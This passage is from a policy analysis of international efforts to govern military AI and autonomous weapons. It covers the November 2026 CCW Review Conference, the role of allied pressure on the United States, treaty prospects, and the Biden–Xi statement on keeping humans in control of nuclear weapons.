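Erskine and Miller argue that international efforts have neglected AI's role in decisions to go to war, and they criticise the Declaration for dealing only with weapons. That reads the text too narrowly, since it covers military AI of every kind. The Declaration's treatment of law better supports their charge of neglect. It refers to international law in general but singles out the law of armed conflict, and it does not mention the UN Charter, which governs whether states may use force. The Seoul document mentions both the Charter and cyber operations, so it comes closer to addressing the accidental war that worries Deeks.

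### Allies as a check on the United States

Deeks puts more hope in close allies than in wide declarations. When Rozenshtein asked who would restrain the United States if Congress cared only about beating China, she pointed to the countries in NATO, the Five Eyes and AUKUS, a defence pact with Australia and Britain. Allies show each other secret systems because each needs to understand how the other's systems work. If an ally's lawyers object to an American system, Washington has to decide whether ignoring the objection is worth the risk of losing that ally's help. Deeks also suggested that foreign buyers might prefer well-tested American AI to Chinese systems, though she wondered whether this was "too Pollyannaish".

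Allied caution has some precedent. Rosen recalls that differing interpretations of international law sometimes impeded joint counter-terrorism operations between the United States and European countries, including drone strikes. She wants allies to avoid this problem with AI by agreeing on the law beforehand. Deeks considers the same friction useful because it makes American officials think again. If the allies adopted the American interpretation, operations would run more smoothly, but this check on American officials would disappear.

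A dispute in late 2025 tested the idea, though it did not involve AI. Britain withheld intelligence because it doubted the legality of American strikes on boats off South America. Washington Monthly (2025) defended this as accountability and said British officials wanted to know the purpose and legal limits of the operations before they resumed sharing. Deeks says a cautious ally can do exactly this. Yet the strikes continued, while Australia deepened its military integration with the United States through AUKUS. An ally's refusal works only if Washington needs that ally's help enough to change course.

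AI would make the allies' task harder. British officials could judge the boat strikes from largely public facts. To judge a strike recommended by an algorithm, they might need to know how the algorithm chose the target, and American officials might not know that themselves. A Social Science Research Council description of Deeks's book says AI makes American decisions more opaque to allies, among others. Rosen suggests removing the most sensitive parts of legal reviews of AI systems and sharing the rest with NATO and the Five Eyes. That would at least give allies' lawyers something specific to question.

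### Washington's position since 2025

The United States endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul under President Biden but declined to endorse the one from A Coruña under President Trump. The contents alone do not explain the change, because much of what the A Coruña document recommends to national governments, namely legal reviews, testing, training and documentation, is already in the Declaration that the United States wrote.

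American domestic policy has also moved towards speed. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and instructed officials to include a right to any lawful use in AI contracts. Both the strategy and the Declaration accept existing law as a limit, so they do not directly conflict. But the Declaration also calls for precautions that take time, such as senior oversight and repeated testing, which a department under orders to move faster has a reason to cut short.

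It is unclear whether the United States still supports the Declaration. Its decision not to endorse the A Coruña document did not cancel its earlier endorsement of the Declaration. The Declaration has no procedure for leaving, so a government can stop following it without announcing anything. American conduct would therefore be better evidence than a formal statement. In 2023 the United States planned regular meetings of the endorsing states and promised to publish information about how it was applying the measures. It could show continued support by holding those meetings and publishing that information.

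Among the Five Eyes, Britain, Canada and Australia endorsed the A Coruña document, while the United States and New Zealand did not. The three endorsers could still cite the document's standards when they plan joint operations, for example by asking to see how the Americans had tested a targeting system. American officials would then have to answer questions based on a document their government had declined to endorse. Deeks has this kind of pressure in mind, but it depends on allies being willing to ask.

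## Whether states will agree on a binding treaty

Deeks predicted that states would not reach a binding global agreement on autonomous weapons without a major crisis. The most direct test of her prediction came in November 2026 at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. The conference, held every five years, had to decide what should follow three years of expert talks. Most parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they ended up with a mandate to write a document whose legal force was undecided.

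### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The government experts' previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). It left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political statement. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed turning the elements into a binding protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, reported Schialer's proposal in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end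 of 2029.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and the parties never adopted one. A clear majority still supported Schialer's plan, and by the midpoint Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced what happened to the text after that.

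| When | What the experts would do | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other "instrument or instruments" | All the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
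| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The result no longer had to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The question of binding force was open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

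Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases to be removed. Delegates said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

The Associated Press also reported the change to "elaborate" and found no commitment to binding rules (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the adopted document. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report to the parties in 2028. They must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

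Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry also saw a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They have a point, since the experts previously had to produce only elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. But the experts' recommendation on its legal form will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States can object in 2028 as they did in 2026.

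### Why Russia and the United States objected

Deeks predicted the outcome, but that does not show her reasons are right. Løvold and other treaty supporters blame the consensus rule, which lets any one of the 128 parties block a decision.

Votes elsewhere show that few states are firmly opposed. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to five with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution referred only to "an instrument", so the states that voted for it did not necessarily support a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries that had expressed support for binding rules, about two-thirds of the UN's members.

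A different voting rule would therefore probably have produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But it would not have made Russia or the United States join the treaty, and Deeks's forecast is about a global agreement. The consensus rule explains why the conference failed better than it explains why those two governments objected.

Deeks would expect states to object to a binding treaty because they do not trust each other to comply. The United States gave other reasons in its paper for the conference, according to 日本時事新聞. It said a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changed, and states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

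An earlier account of the American position, in Breaking Defense (2023), is closer to Deeks's. It summarised the worry as being that a treaty would hobble useful technology in "those countries that actually comply", which is a concern about cheating. Governments rarely list all their motives in a working paper, so mistrust may still have mattered in 2026. But the simpler explanation that states resist limits on weapons they expect to need fits the public record at least as well.

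### Whether existing law is enough

Deeks was more accurate in predicting that states might reach "basic agreement" about how existing law covers autonomous weapons. The September report is such an agreement. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts accepted that these weapons should operate under responsible human command, with suitable limits on target types and on the area and length of an operation. Forces should be able to shut the weapons down where feasible, and responsibility for their use cannot pass to a machine.

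Deeks also correctly expected such an agreement to be contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, complained that the experts had largely restated general principles. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The committee says the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

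The American case against going beyond existing law starts from the point, made in a US submission to the UN, that the law of armed conflict "applies to the use of any weapon system". Few governments dispute that, but it does not settle whether more specific rules would help. The same law already protected civilians from landmines when most states decided to ban them. Under a general principle, each army judges its own weapons, and outsiders may discover a bad judgement only after people have died.

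The American argument is stronger against a badly drawn ban. A treaty prohibiting every autonomous weapon that targets people would rule out a drone that searches for targets in a crowded town, but also an accurate one confined to a trench from which all civilians have fled. If the army shelled the trench instead and hit a nearby village, people would have died because of the ban.

Deeks herself questions whether anyone can reliably turn this law into code. She cites a speed-limit experiment, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* by Shay and colleagues, in which programmers got different results partly because they had to settle questions the law left open. Weapons designers face similar choices. One team might let a drone fire at 80% confidence that a figure is a soldier, while another might require 99%. Both could claim to have followed the rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from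 civilians.

The experiment is limited as evidence about weapons. It compared programmers with each other and did not test whether machines apply the law worse than people, who also disagree about what counts as excessive harm to civilians. The programmers wrote rules by hand, whereas modern targeting software learns from examples. But learning does not remove the problem, because somebody still chooses the examples and the level of confidence required.

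The result also gives treaty supporters an argument. If each army fills the gaps in the law for itself, armies will probably differ as widely as the programmers did. States could narrow those differences by agreeing on more detailed rules, binding or not.

### What would count as a crisis

Deaths alone have not led states to agree on a binding treaty. None followed the drone swarm near Bakhmut, and armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). One could reply that no crisis has happened yet, because the law already allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to choose targets independently had appeared only in select instances.

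Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had endangered the same governments that had to make the concessions, which suggests that states might be more willing to agree when they are at risk themselves. If so, the runaway exchange between American and foreign cyber systems that Deeks fears would be more likely to lead to a treaty than a massacre by a militia's drones, even if the massacre killed far more people.

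A crisis might also change little. Gas caused enormous suffering in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed to ban its use, but the United States did not ratify that agreement until 1975. A government that watches an enemy's autonomous weapons succeed may decide to buy its own. Deeks's wording allows for this, since she presents a crisis as necessary for a treaty but does not say it would be enough.

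States have occasionally agreed on binding rules without a crisis. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in war. The United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol, which had 111 parties by May 2026. The ban is the best counterexample to the claim that major powers accept new limits on weapons only after a disaster. It is a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier and gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers.

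Deeks's prediction could be shown wrong if its terms were defined in advance. Otherwise, anyone could explain a successful treaty afterwards by finding a crisis that preceded it. Suppose "global" means that the United States, Russia and China all join, and a "major crisis" is an event that at least one of them publicly treats as a threat to its own security. If the CCW adopted a binding protocol in 2028 and all three joined without such an event, she would be wrong. Another failure to agree in 2028 would be only weak evidence for her prediction, because the consensus rule makes failure likely whatever the reason for the objections.

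### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already identified two ways to do so: an independent process among willing states and negotiations through the UN General Assembly.

States negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which they signed the following year. Norway did much the same after the CCW's parties failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2006, and that treaty was finished in 2008. No state had a veto in either negotiation, and those that opposed the aim could stay away.

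The General Assembly decides by majority vote. Its resolutions do not generally bind states, but it can adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which approved it within a week. The October vote on autonomous weapons suggests that a similar move could succeed, although some governments that want negotiations may not want them without the major powers.

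Japan's position shows why states might hesitate to agree to a binding treaty. In 2024 its government called for effective rules instead of legally binding ones and wanted the states with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 considers this reasonable, because a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons.

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The United States, which never joined the cluster munitions treaty, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably be hardest to keep for countries bordering a well-armed state that hasn't joined it.

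Such a treaty could still do some good. Members would have to control their own armies and could stop their companies from selling banned systems or parts for them. If some of Washington's allies joined, their officers might have to refuse to take part in some American operations, which would add to the allied pressure Deeks hopes for. The treaty would also give the Red Cross and others a definite standard to cite against governments that had not signed.

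A treaty outside the CCW would not fit neatly into Deeks's scheme. It might have a hundred members, many of them with little military AI of their own, whereas she expects rules to come from small groups of like-minded states, mostly close allies with advanced military technology. Such a treaty would not refute her forecast, but it would be larger and more formal than the alternatives she describes.

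The UN has also begun separate talks on military AI in general. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warned that states might be missing a chance to align these talks with the debate on autonomous weapons. The wider talks suit Deeks's concerns better because they can cover software that recommends targets or advises commanders. But governments that could not agree to "negotiate" about one class of weapon are unlikely to accept binding rules for all these tools soon.

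### Human control of nuclear weapons

In her Lieber Institute essay, Deeks wrote that the United States, Russia and China might keep autonomous tools out of nuclear command and control, even if they agreed on little else. This partly happened in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

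The agreement was narrower than the one she had in mind. It was a political statement with no means of verification, it did not include Russia, and it covered only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as the two leaders promised, but would base it on false information.

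China accepted the principle only two months after declining to endorse the REAIM document from Seoul, which contained a similar one. It therefore probably did not decline because it wanted to let machines launch nuclear weapons. The principle has not spread steadily since, and the 2026 REAIM document omits it.

Biden and Xi could agree without inspections partly because neither gave up much by doing so. A leader who lets a machine start a nuclear war loses personal control over the most important decision a government can make, whatever rivals do. But an army that renounces autonomous drones may lose battles to one that keeps them. The nuclear statement is good evidence for Deeks's exception but gives little reason to expect similar agreement on weapons that armies want to use.
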